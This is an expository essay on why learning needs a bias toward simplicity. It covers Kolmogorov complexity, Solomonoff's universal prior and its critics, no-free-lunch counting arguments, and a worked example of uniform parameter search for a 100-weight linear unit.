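# Searching Model Parameters with a Bias Toward Simplicity: Why Uniform Search Fails and What Occam Priors Change

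## Parameters, simplicity and search: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula reproduce a set of examples. All but the smallest models have far too many possible settings to try them all, and many settings that reproduce the examples give poor answers on anything else, so it matters which settings the search favours. One long-standing proposal, which Ray Solomonoff formalised in 1964, is to favour simple ones. A counting argument seems to show that a learner has no other choice, but how widely it applies depends on whether the parameters themselves or the model's behaviour must be simple.

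### Models and parameter sets

The formula y = ax + b is a model with two parameters, a and b. Training it on a few points means finding a slope a and an intercept b whose line passes close to those points. A neural network works on the same principle but has many more parameters. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the products and sends the result to other units, usually after applying a fixed operation to the sum.

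Neural networks are trained to generalize, which means to be accurate on cases that were not in the training data. A good fit to the training data does not guarantee this. Networks typically have more parameters than they need to fit their examples, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that only some of the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new cases.

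The usual training method is gradient descent. A computer starts with small random weights. It then calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error L on the examples changes with each weight w, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats these updates until the error is low enough.

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a model with n parameters of b bits each has N = nb bits. A parameter set is a string of N bits that gives every parameter a value. The parameter space is the set of all 2^N such strings. Ten 32-bit parameters take up 320 bits and have about 2 × 10^96 possible parameter sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

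### Algorithmic entropy

When a parameter set is written as a string of bits, we can measure its simplicity by how simple the string is to describe. In *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, Piepenbrock and Brugman compare 00101101 with 01010101. Eight tosses of a fair coin produce each string with probability 1 in 256. But the second string is simpler because it can be described as "01" repeated four times, while the first has no such summary.

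Kolmogorov complexity, also called algorithmic entropy and written K, quantifies this difference. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, on a fixed universal computer (a machine that can run any program). The measure is not much use for eight-bit strings, because any program's overhead outweighs the string. The difference becomes clear when both strings are 10,000 bits long. A loop that prints "01" 5,000 times needs only a few fixed instructions and the number 5,000, which takes 13 bits. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the whole string and a command to print it.

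Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why with Java and LISP. Somebody can write a compiler in LISP that runs Java programs. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so K(x) in LISP exceeds K(x) in Java by at most the length of the compiler. The same holds in the other direction. The constant may be large, so Grünwald and Vitányi see little meaning in a statement of the form "K(a) = b" about one particular string. The measure is more useful for long strings, where compression can shorten the description by more than the length of the compiler.

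No program can compute K for every string. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints x, one would have to run every shorter program and see what it prints, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Upper bounds are easy to find. The length of any program that prints x is one, and so is the size of x compressed with an ordinary tool such as gzip, plus the length of the decompressor. But there is no general way to know how far the true value lies below such a bound. Finding a short program for a parameter set therefore shows that the set is simple, while failing to find one is very little evidence that it is complex.

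A parameter set is simple if a program much shorter than N bits can produce it. How much shorter is a matter of choice, so the theorems state the difference explicitly as k bits.

### From parameters to functions

A model's parameters determine the function it uses to predict an output from each input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, named this link the parameter-function map, which takes each parameter set to the function the model computes with it. In their account, the map matters because a training algorithm moves through parameter space, while generalization is a property of the function.

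The map can send many parameter sets to the same function. Take a model with two weights that computes f(x) = w2·w1·x. The weights (2, 3), (3, 2), (1, 6) and (−2, −3) all give 6x. If the weights can be fractions, multiplying w1 by any nonzero number and dividing w2 by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the same effect in real architectures. In many of them, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes.

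Suppose each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes four bits. The 256 possible parameter sets compute only 60 different functions, and some functions have more parameter sets than others. Eight parameter sets compute 6x, but only one, (−8, −8), computes 64x. Thirty-one compute the function that always returns 0, because a single zero weight is enough to produce it.

A simple function, meaning one that a short program can compute, need not come from a simple parameter set. Suppose that in the last case w2 is 10,000 bits long instead of four, with each bit chosen by coin toss, and w1 is zero. The parameter set now has an algorithmic entropy of about 10,000 bits, but the function is still "return 0".

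This is also true outside toy models. Schwartzman (2021), in *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that a network with newly randomized weights has high algorithmic entropy, although the function it computes may well be simple. According to *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), directly compressing a trained network's weights gives a poor estimate of its complexity, because the weights still contain random information from their starting values and the training procedure.

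In the other direction there is a guarantee. Hutter (2007), in a short guide also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists among the basic properties of K that a computation cannot add much to it: the output of a computation has at most the entropy of the input plus that of the computation itself, up to a constant. For a model this means

K(function) ≤ K(parameter set) + K(formula) + a constant.

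A program that writes the weights can be joined to one that evaluates the model's formula, and the combined program computes the function. So a simple parameter set in a model with a short formula always computes a simple function. But a simple function may have simple parameter sets, patternless ones, or both. The number of simple parameter sets is therefore only a lower bound on the number that compute simple functions, which can be enormously larger.

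### Priors and ways of searching

A prior is the probability assigned to each candidate before seeing any data. The uniform prior over parameter sets of N bits gives each one probability 2^-N. Uniform search tries parameter sets drawn from that prior, so a patternless string is as likely to be drawn as a string of zeros. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) remark in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that no truly uniform prior exists when weights can be any real number. Researchers then use something similar, such as a uniform draw within fixed limits or a Gaussian (the bell curve).

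Guess and Check is the plainest way of turning a prior into a learning method. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a prior over parameter sets.
2. Draw a whole parameter set from it, without looking at the training data.
3. Run the model with these parameters on the training data.
4. Stop if it fits, or if the error falls below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise discard the parameter set and go back to the draw.

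Guess and Check draws each set of parameters independently, so a near miss doesn't guide later draws. This makes the method far too slow for large models but useful for theory. Because it follows no path through parameter space, any success must come from the prior and the parameter-function map, whereas gradient descent might owe its success to the path it takes.

The volume of a property is the share of parameter space, measured by the prior, that has it. With the two four-bit weights and a uniform prior, the parameter sets that compute 6x have volume 8/256, or 1/32. If the only training example is input 1 and output 6, only those eight parameter sets fit, and Guess and Check needs 32 draws on average to find one. If 6x is the true function, any of the eight also gives the right answer on every other input. If the only example is instead input 0 and output 0, all 256 parameter sets fit.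 The search then ends at the first draw, and the chance that it has found 6x is 1 in 32, the same as before there were any data.

Alexander and colleagues measure volume as a share of the parameter sets that fit the training data, rather than a share of all parameter sets. Dividing a share of all parameter sets by the volume of everything that fits converts it to their measure. The comparison between good fits and bad fits is the same under both measures.

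An Occam prior is any prior that gives simpler candidates more probability. It is named after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. Solomonoff's version, the universal prior, gives a program of length L bits the weight 2^-L, which is the chance that L coin tosses spell out exactly that program. No program can be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. The probability of a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it. The shortest programs contribute most of this sum, so it is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string.

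The universal prior can give a simple string far more probability than a uniform prior does. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the 64-bit string made of 32 repetitions of "01". The uniform prior gives this string a probability of 2^-64, while the universal prior gives it at least 2^-20, which is about 18 trillion times as much. However, the universal prior is uncomputable, like K, so any practical search with an Occam prior has to use a substitute.

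### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument for a search that favours simplicity is quick to state:

1. Simple parameter sets are rare. Of all strings of N bits, fewer than one in 2^k can be compressed by more than k bits, a bound that Grünwald and Vitányi obtain by counting the available programs. For a saving of 20 bits, that is fewer than one in a million.
2. More parameters do not make them less rare. N does not appear in the bound, so it is the same for ten weights and for ten billion.
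3. A learner that is to predict new cases must therefore favour simple parameter sets, because uniform search will almost never come across one.

Simple parameter sets are rare at any model size because parameters are strings of bits, and few strings of bits are simple. This holds whatever the model computes and whatever the data look like. The conclusion about what a learner must do concerns prediction, and it needs two premises beyond the counting argument.

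One idea is that simplicity is related to accuracy on new cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend a version of this idea in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They argue that no learner can predict anything without some bias that the data did not provide, though they grant that what counts as simple depends on the description language. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly recommends combining a very flexible model with a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity.

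The other premise is that the simplicity has to be in the parameters. A small example from Buzaglo and colleagues shows that the argument can fail when only the function is simple. In the example, a model's parameter set is a string of C bits in some description language, and the model reads the string only as far as the first end marker. Everything after the marker is padding. If the string is drawn uniformly, a predictor with a 10-bit description, marker included, appears whenever the first 10 bits match that description. It therefore turns up at least once in 1,024 draws on average, whether C is a hundred or a million. When C is large, nearly all the strings that produce this predictor are patternless after the marker, so they are complex parameter sets. The counting bound still holds, but uniform search finds the simple function easily because the uniform prior over parameters acts as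 an Occam prior over functions.

The effect depends on the padding. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider a language without it, in which the candidates are all valid descriptions of up to C bits, each ending at its marker and all equally likely. Because long descriptions vastly outnumber short ones, uniform search then nearly always picks a long one. Whether uniform search is hopeless for a given model therefore depends on how much redundancy of the kind padding provides is in its parameter-function map, and on which functions benefit from it.

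## A function on nineteen numbers: why an unbiased learner learns nothing

Ebtekar and colleagues use an example small enough to count by hand to show why a learner needs a bias. A function f takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

### Counting the functions that fit

Such a function is a list of 19 outputs, each with 19 possible values, so there are 19^19 functions, or about 2 × 10^24. The observations fix three outputs and leave 16 free, so 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Setting f(0) to any value, whether 0, 9 or 18, fixes one more output and leaves 19^15 functions, so the functions that fit are split evenly over all 19 possible answers.

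A learner with a uniform prior over functions therefore gives every value of f(0) a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it had any data. Further observations do not help. Even when 18 of the 19 outputs are known, 19 functions still fit, and each gives a different value for the last one.

Guess and Check would need 19^3 = 6,859 draws on average to find a function that fits, and that function would give the correct value of f(0) one time in 19. Ebtekar and colleagues also consider a statistician who holds back some observations as a test and keeps drawing until a function passes. That function matches the test cases because the statistician selected it for doing so, but its values everywhere else are still random.

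A cleverer rule does no better on average. If its answer depends only on the three observations, it gives the same answer whichever of the 19^16 functions is the true one, so it is right for one in 19 of them. Results of this kind are known as no free lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. For problems with two possible labels, every learner is right on exactly 50% of the cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible labellings. The paper uses a sequence of one million 1s to illustrate how severe the theorem's assumption is. If all sequences are equally likely, the next element is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

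The uniform prior in this example is over functions. For a lookup table whose 19 parameters each store one output, this is the same as a uniform prior over parameter sets, so uniform search through the table's parameters learns nothing. When a neural network's weights are drawn uniformly, functions that more weight settings produce are more likely to be drawn. Averaged over all 19^19 possible targets, the network still does no better than chance, but it can do much better when the target is one of these more likely functions.

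### Why past problems do not supply the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner can't get its bias from past problems unless it already has a bias about which series of problems are likely. If each of the 19^19 functions has a number, a series of N problems is itself a function, from a problem's place in the series to the number of its solution. After the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m problems, the series that fit them split evenly over all 19^19 possible solutions to problem m + 1. So if all series were equally likely at the start, seeing a hundred straight lines gives the learner no evidence that the next function will be a straight line too.

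Evolution has the same limitation. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day, the creatures all receive one input x, and only those whose function returns x survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

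A small initial bias is enough to change this. Suppose one creature in a million starts with f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Each day with a new input removes 18 out of 19 of the others. The creatures with f(x) = x make up 0.7% of the survivors after three days, 12% after four, 71% after five and 98% after six. Selection can amplify a bias very quickly, but only if one exists at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this bias came from chemistry, because molecules that combine at random form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

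### What makes f(x) = x a better guess

Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits all three observations. But so does the cubic

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

if we divide each result by 19 and keep the remainder, so that it stays between 0 and 18. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so g matches the observations. At 0 it gives −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Statistical learning theory partly justifies preferring the line. The fewer functions a class contains, the less likely it is that one of them fits by chance. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or lower but only 361 straight lines. Only one of the lines fits the observations, while nineteen of the polynomials do, one for each value of f(0), so a learner that treats those nineteen alike still predicts nothing.

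But g also belongs to a small class. Ebtekar and colleagues give the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, with a and b free. This class also has 361 members, and g is the only one that fits the observations. The class looks rigged because its first two terms come from multiplying out g, which was built from the observations. That objection is to how the class was chosen. If the true function were g and someone had named this class in advance, it would have predicted perfectly and the straight lines would have failed.

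Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule either. "Round down to the nearest ten" is easy to state, and returns 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the rest. A polynomial that matches this function must have degree at least ten, because it is zero at ten inputs but not everywhere.

### Solomonoff's answer and its error bound

Solomonoff's universal prior uses program length in place of degree and gives a program of L bits weight 2^-L. In the example, suppose that in some language the program "return x" takes 15 bits, the shortest program for g takes 40, and a 10-bit instruction means "read the outputs from the table that follows". A table of 19 outputs takes 81 bits, so every function has a 91-bit program of this kind.

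Before the observations, the table programs together have about 26 times the weight of "return x". The observations rule out all but one in 6,859 of the tables but don't rule out "return x", which now has about 260 times the weight of the remaining tables combined. The cubic also fits, but it has only one 33-millionth of the weight of "return x". If these were the only programs, the probability that f(0) = 0 would be over 99%.

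Solomonoff's general result concerns sequences of bits. Let μ be the true source, a computable rule that gives the probability of each next bit, and let M be the predictor based on the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound that Solomonoff proved in 1978:

Σ_t E[ Σ_b (M(b | past) − μ(b | past))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

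The outer sum runs over all time steps and the inner one over the two possible next bits. E is the average over the pasts that the source can produce.

If the gap between the predicted and true probability of each possible next bit is squared and summed over every step, the expected total is finite. Its upper limit is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source, plus a constant. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 693 plus the constant. A predictor that was off by 0.1 on both bits would add 0.02 at each step, so, ignoring the constant, it could be that far off for about 35,000 steps in total, however long the sequence.

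The proof uses the fact that M is a weighted sum over programs, one of which computes μ and has a weight of about 2^-K(μ). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M gives every sequence at least that weight times the probability μ gives it. A predictor's loss, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. M's total loss therefore exceeds μ's by at most about K(μ) bits, for a sequence of any length. The bound follows because the expected squared error at each step is no larger than the expected difference in loss.

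When the source is deterministic, the result limits the number of mistakes. According to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, that number is of the order of K(μ). For a 100-bit source, the limit is about 139 plus a constant, even if the sequence never ends. The forum post *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* extends the standard bound to labelled inputs, as in the nineteen-number example.

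None of this contradicts the no free lunch theorems. A typical function on nineteen numbers has no program much shorter than its table, and for a source that complex the bound allows a mistake on every bit. Solomonoff's predictor does well on simple sources, and the bound guarantees good predictions in a particular world only if that world is simple.

### The choice of language

The 15 and 40 bits above came from an invented language. If they were swapped, the prediction would be 9. A language with g as a built-in operation would swap them, because its users would have to write f(x) = x as g(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

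Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point with a row of zeros. In Python, printing zeros forever takes a shorter program than printing ten zeros and then ones forever. On what he calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the reverse is true. The name recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and otherwise blue. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves more generally that for any finite set of hypotheses and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them in that order, and that no finite amount of data rules such a language out.

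The usual defence is that changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026) replies in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of the choices matters. The constant becomes comparatively small if we fix two languages and then let the sequence grow, but the difference can be "literally anything" if we start from a particular sequence and then choose the languages. Three observations of a function on nineteen numbers clearly fall under the second case.

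Sterkenburg also argues that calling a prior a preference for simplicity is uninformative unless we specify the description language. Any prior corresponds to a code that describes a candidate of probability p in about log2(1/p) bits, so whatever the prior favours is "simple" in that code. Even the uniform prior has such a code, in which every function on nineteen numbers takes 81 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this point. They list Neth and Sterkenburg among the critics of Solomonoff's prior as a standard for induction, along with Simon McGregor and Daniel Herrmann, whose 2020 article disputes the case for Occam's razor from learning theory.

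Sterkenburg also points out that the proof of the bound requires M to give the true source some positive weight, but does not use the fact that short programs get more. He shows that the same family of universal predictors can arise from any computable set of positive weights, so he doubts that Occam's razor contributes anything to their long-run success. In the short run the weights do matter, because the limit on the extra loss is log2(1/w) for a source of weight w. They also cannot all be equal, since infinitely many positive weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero, as Li and Vitanyi (1989) note in *Inductive reasoning and Kolmogorov complexity*. Some candidates must therefore get more weight than others, but the mathematics does not require these to be the ones that people call simple.

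Neth concludes that defenders of the universal prior face a dilemma. They answer the language problem by showing that predictors built on different languages eventually agree as data accumulate. They answer the problem that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always come to agree, so the two answers do not work together. Hilary Putnam also showed that for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence it never learns. We can compute this sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gave a probability of at most one half.

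### Measuring length from what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues count the bits that somebody would need in addition to the information already available, rather than looking for a neutral language. They call the available information the "information vantage point". Sending someone the text of *Hamlet* might take the whole play, a compressed file if the recipient can unpack it, or a one-line command if the recipient has internet access. Someone who has memorized the play needs only the title.

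In their theory, q is a string that contains everything the learner can look up, and M^q is Solomonoff's predictor with programs that can read q. q includes an interpreter for any language the learner knows, so using that language takes only the few bits needed to point to it. If the learner knows ordinary arithmetic, f(x) = x takes few bits to specify, and a program could have selected it after the first observation. To build g, a program also needs the numbers 4, 8 and 11. There are 969 ways to choose three inputs out of 19, so this takes about 10 more bits, which encode information about which observations would turn up.

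Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor on any data x. Write p for the rival's code and L for the total loss in bits. Then

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

I(p : x) is the number of bits by which the rival's code shortens the description of the data for someone who already has q. If the rival does better by 50 bits, its code must already have contained about 50 bits of information about the data that were not in q. Random bits in the code add to this information only if they happen to match the data. A second theorem shows that, on average, a program of r bits, even one that uses random numbers, cannot generate code with more than about r bits of such information. So nobody who starts from q and adds little new code can expect to build a predictor much better than M^q.

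Unlike Solomonoff's bound, this result does not assume that the source is simple, or even computable. But it only compares predictors. If the world is unpredictable, M^q does badly and so does every realistic rival. Two learners with different information can also make different predictions and each have the same guarantee. The theorem therefore settles which language a particular learner should use, but it does not show that the learner's predictions will be right. Sterkenburg had already remarked that arguments for one universal machine over another look much like arguments for a particular bias, and I think the vantage point is best read as such an argument, though a good one.

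The constant depends on the reference machine, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a sensible choice of machine keeps it small. But three observations of the function carry only about 13 bits of information, so even a modest constant can outweigh them, and the theorem does not settle the value of f(0). The theorem also covers only logarithmic loss. If a predictor has to choose 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of mistakes, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong. On that same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. M^q is still uncomputable, so any program that approximates it loses the full guarantee.

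### How compressible real data are

Whether a bias toward short programs suits the world is partly an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues compressed two standard datasets with the ordinary tool bzip2, including the size of the decompression program in the total. They then shuffled the data and compressed them again to check that the savings did not come merely from a wasteful file format.

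| Dataset | Compressed | Shuffled, then compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Review Full (text) | 393.2 MB | 836.7 MB |
| LibriSpeech (speech recordings) | 8.36 GB | 9.69 GB |

The order of the data accounts for more than half of the shuffled size in the text and about 14% in the audio. If all datasets of the same size were equally likely, the probability of getting one this compressible would be less than 10^-1,292,913,987 for the text and 10^-47,632,711,550 for the audio. Since bzip2 gives only an upper bound on K, the true complexity may be much lower.

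These figures describe the inputs, but a classifier has to predict labels, so Goldblum and colleagues also used trained networks to compress labels. The more probability a network gives to the correct labels, the fewer bits it takes to record them. For most of the tables they tried, and for image collections such as CIFAR-10, the compressed labels, the compressed weights and about 2.5 KB of code were together much smaller than a plain list of labels.

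They also prove that this cannot happen with random labels. For n cases with labels drawn uniformly from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + a constant).

Guessing at random among C classes gives a loss of ln C. To do noticeably better, a classifier needs a description whose length grows with the number of cases, which amounts to memorizing the labels.

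A short description that fits the training data comes with a guarantee for new cases. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound that assumes the cases are independent draws from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with a K-bit description has an error rate on new cases that exceeds its training error by at most √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where n is the number of training cases. For 1,000 bits and 50,000 training cases, that is 8.4 percentage points with 99% confidence. The bound holds for any language fixed before seeing the data, a condition that the rigged class of cubics violated. Compressibility matters because a gruesome language has the same guarantee, but the guarantee is useless if real labels have no short description in that language.

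Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the measurements, but they ask what the low complexity is relative to, and why. Past datasets were compressible with Python and bzip2. Expecting the same of future datasets means learning from past problems, and the counting argument for series of problems shows that this requires a prior bias. The evidence is therefore a good reason to use a simplicity bias for anyone who already expects the future to resemble the past, but it cannot persuade a learner that starts with no expectations.

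## A unit with 100 weights: how rare simple parameter sets are

Uniform search through a lookup table learns nothing, because each entry is independent. A neural network computes all its answers with one formula, so fitting some inputs restricts its possible answers on others. To see whether this lets uniform search learn, we can count the parameter sets in a small model that are simple and those that fit the data.

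### Counting the short programs

Take a parameter set of N bits. It is compressible by more than c bits if some program shorter than N − c bits prints it. There is one program of zero bits, and there are at most two of one bit, four of two bits and so on. The number of programs shorter than N − c bits is therefore at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−c−1) = 2^(N−c) − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(N−c) parameter sets have a program this short. There are 2^N parameter sets in total, so the share with such a program is below 2^−c.

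The proof needs only the fact that a program has one output. Changing the programming language changes which strings have short programs, but the limit on how many can have them stays the same. The same limit applies to any compressor, however clever. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, asks readers why they wouldn't buy a program advertised as shrinking every long enough file to 90% of its size. Fewer than one in 2^799,999 files of one megabyte (8 million bits) can shrink that much.

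### What happens as parameters are added

Whether simple parameter sets become rarer as a model grows depends on what "simple" means. The table gives upper limits on the share of parameter sets that are simple, for models of 800 and 8,000 bits. The last two rows both use the fact that there are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits.

| Meaning of "simple" | Share is below | N = 800 | N = 8,000 |
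|---|---|---|---|
| Saves more than c bits (c = 20) | 2^-c | 2^-20 | 2^-20 |
| K is at most k bits (k = 100) | 2^(k+1−N) | 2^-699 | 2^-7,899 |
| K is at most half of N | 2^(1−N/2) | 2^-399 | 2^-3,999 |

The upper limit on the share of parameter sets is independent of N only if the saving is fixed. In that case the share also has a lower limit independent of N, so it stays within a fixed range as N grows. The lower limit comes from the parameter sets that start with a run of c + d zeros. A program can print any of them from the length of the run and the remaining bits, and it saves more than c bits if d is large enough to offset the length of the instructions. These sets make up 2^-(c+d) of the total, and d depends on c and the language but not on N.

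This assumes that the program is given N. If it has to mark its own end, it needs extra bits to encode the length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the resulting limit for a string x of n bits as K(x) ≤ n + K(n) + a constant, so K(x) can be larger than n. Under that convention, the share of strings that can be shortened by a given number of bits falls slowly as N grows. For a model, it seems reasonable not to count the bits needed to specify N, because the architecture fixes it.

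If the required saving is a fixed proportion of the total length, the fraction of parameter sets that qualify shrinks very quickly as the length grows. English, in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, considers functions that take a 32-bit integer and return another. A table of all the outputs takes 32 × 2^32 = 2^37 bits. Compressing it by more than one part in 1,024, or just under 0.1%, saves more than 2^27 bits. Fewer than one table in 2^134,217,728 can be compressed that much. English counts descriptions of functions rather than weights, but the arithmetic is the same. He also notes that compressible descriptions are plentiful in absolute number. Adding parameters increases the number of simple parameter sets with a given saving, but the number of patternless ones grows at least as fast.

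The argument against uniform search depends on the share of parameter sets whose K is at most a fixed k, not the share that save a fixed number of bits. A parameter set of 8 million bits that saves 20 bits still has a K of 7,999,980, which is no help in predicting anything. The error guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues use depends on how large K is compared with the number of training cases. If the data and the rule behind them stay the same while the model grows, the largest K that still gives a useful guarantee stays the same too. The upper limit on the share of parameter sets with a K that small then falls by a factor of 256 with each additional 8-bit weight. The familiar statement that the share is constant is therefore correct for a fixed saving, but it understates the difficulty for a learner that needs a short description.

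### Are trained weights simpler?

In *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the estimated complexity of the trained weights in 200 pretrained models, each with up to 100 million parameters, with that of randomly initialized weights. Their method cuts the weights into small blocks. It estimates the complexity of each distinct block from how often small Turing machines (simple idealized computers) print it, and adds only the logarithm of the number of times the block occurs. They report lower estimates after training and conclude that training creates repeated structure.

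If this carries over to K, training does not pick parameter sets the way uniform search does. But an estimate from small blocks can miss a very short program. Software usually computes "random" starting weights from a seed of perhaps 64 bits. A program containing the seed and the random number generator's code can print all of them, so the starting weights of a large network are algorithmically simple, although no ordinary compressor would detect this. A program that prints the trained weights may also need to contain the training data. The measurements are therefore better evidence that training increases visible repetition in the weights than that it lowers their true K.

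The counting bound applies to truly random draws, but uniform search on a computer usually relies on a pseudorandom generator. A generator with a 64-bit seed produces only simple parameter sets once the model is large enough. These sets don't predict any better, because the seed is unrelated to the data. Simplicity helps a learner only when the short program is also related to the rule it has to learn.

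### A fit in about a billion draws

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) includes a task small enough to work out in full. A linear unit multiplies each of 100 input bits by a weight and adds up the products. It has to learn to output the number of ones in its input from only three training examples. Schmidhuber's program-based search solves the task, as the next section describes.

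Only one parameter set gives the correct answer on every input. An input with a single 1 in position i makes the unit output w_i, and the correct answer is 1, so every weight must be 1.

Suppose each weight is a signed 8-bit number, from −128 to 127, so that N = 800. The example inputs have 25, 50 and 75 ones, as in cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, a recent reimplementation. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the ones fill the first 25, 50 and 75 positions. A parameter set then fits all three examples if and only if each of the three groups of weights, in positions 1–25, 26–50 and 51–75, adds up to 25. The last 25 weights can be anything.

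The chance of a fit follows in four steps:

1. A uniformly drawn weight has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 73.9.
2. The sum of 25 such weights has an average of −12.5 and a standard deviation of 5 × 73.9, or about 370. It is close to a bell curve.
3. Near the centre of that curve, the chance of any particular whole number is about 1/(370 × √(2π)), or 1 in 930. The value 25 is close enough to the centre for this to hold.
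4. The three sums involve different weights, so the chance that all of them equal 25 is about 1 in 930³, or 1 in 800 million. That is roughly 2^-30.

If the ones are in random positions, the three sums overlap and the chance of a fit is typically about 1 in 1.4 billion, which is still close to 2^-30. A computer that tries a billion parameter sets per second would find a fit in about a second.

### The rule in 2^800 draws

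Each uniform draw has a 2^-800 chance of picking the all-ones parameter set, so uniform search needs an average of 2^800 draws, or about 7 × 10^240, to find it. The same computer would take about 10^224 years. It would find a vast number of other fits in that time, because about 2^770 parameter sets match the three examples.

A typical one of these parameter sets is useless on new inputs. Suppose each bit of a new input is a coin toss, so that the input selects about half of the weights in each block of 25. In the first three blocks, the examples fixed the sum of all 25 weights but not the sum of any half, which leaves the variance of about six independent weights per block. The last block contributes the variance of 12 or 13. The total is the variance of about 30 weights, so the typical error is √30 × 73.9, or about 400, while the correct answer is usually between 40 and 60. A parameter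 set drawn without using any examples has a typical error of about 530.

The unit's formula alone produces some generalization. Every set of weights that fits the examples is also correct on the input with ones in exactly positions 26–50, because the examples determine the sum of those weights. But only eight of the 2^100 possible inputs are of this kind, including the three examples and the input with no ones.

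Testing the fits doesn't help much. Suppose we hold back a fourth example, with ones in random positions, and keep drawing until a parameter set passes that too. About one fit in a thousand does, so the search now needs around 2^40 draws, and the typical error on a fifth input is still about 400. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same effect for the statistician who holds back test cases.

Nor do more training data make uniform search any better at finding the rule. Its chance per draw is the chance of a fit multiplied by the chance that a fit is the rule:

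2^-800 ≈ 2^-30 × 2^-770.

More examples reduce the first factor and increase the second, but their product stays the same. With 100 examples that each contain a single 1 in a different position, only the all-ones set fits. The search can then return only the correct set, but finding it takes 2^800 draws.

Uniform search is still hopeless in practice if the learner doesn't need to be exactly right. Allowing each weight to be 0, 1 or 2 raises the chance of success only to (3/256)^100, or about 2^-641.

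Gradient descent does fairly well on the three examples above if all the weights start at zero and may be fractions. Piepenbrock and Brugman expect it to struggle on this task because an example changes only the weights of the inputs that are switched on. But weights in the same block of 25 always receive the same update, so they stay equal. The first 75 all end at 1, and the last 25 stay at 0. The trained unit misses 12 or 13 ones on an average input, which is wrong, but far less so than the typical fit. It does better because the starting point and the form of the updates together favour repetitive weights.

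### Expected draws under the universal prior

If a prior gives a parameter set probability p, Guess and Check needs 1/p draws on average to find it. Under the universal prior, the shortest program for a string x alone contributes 2^-K to its probability P(x), so the expected number of draws is at most 2^K. Since many longer programs print the same string, one might expect the true number to be much lower. The coding theorem, which Bédard proves in his notes, rules this out:

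2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c · 2^-K(x),

where the constant c is the same for every string. The expected number of draws is therefore 2^K up to a constant factor.

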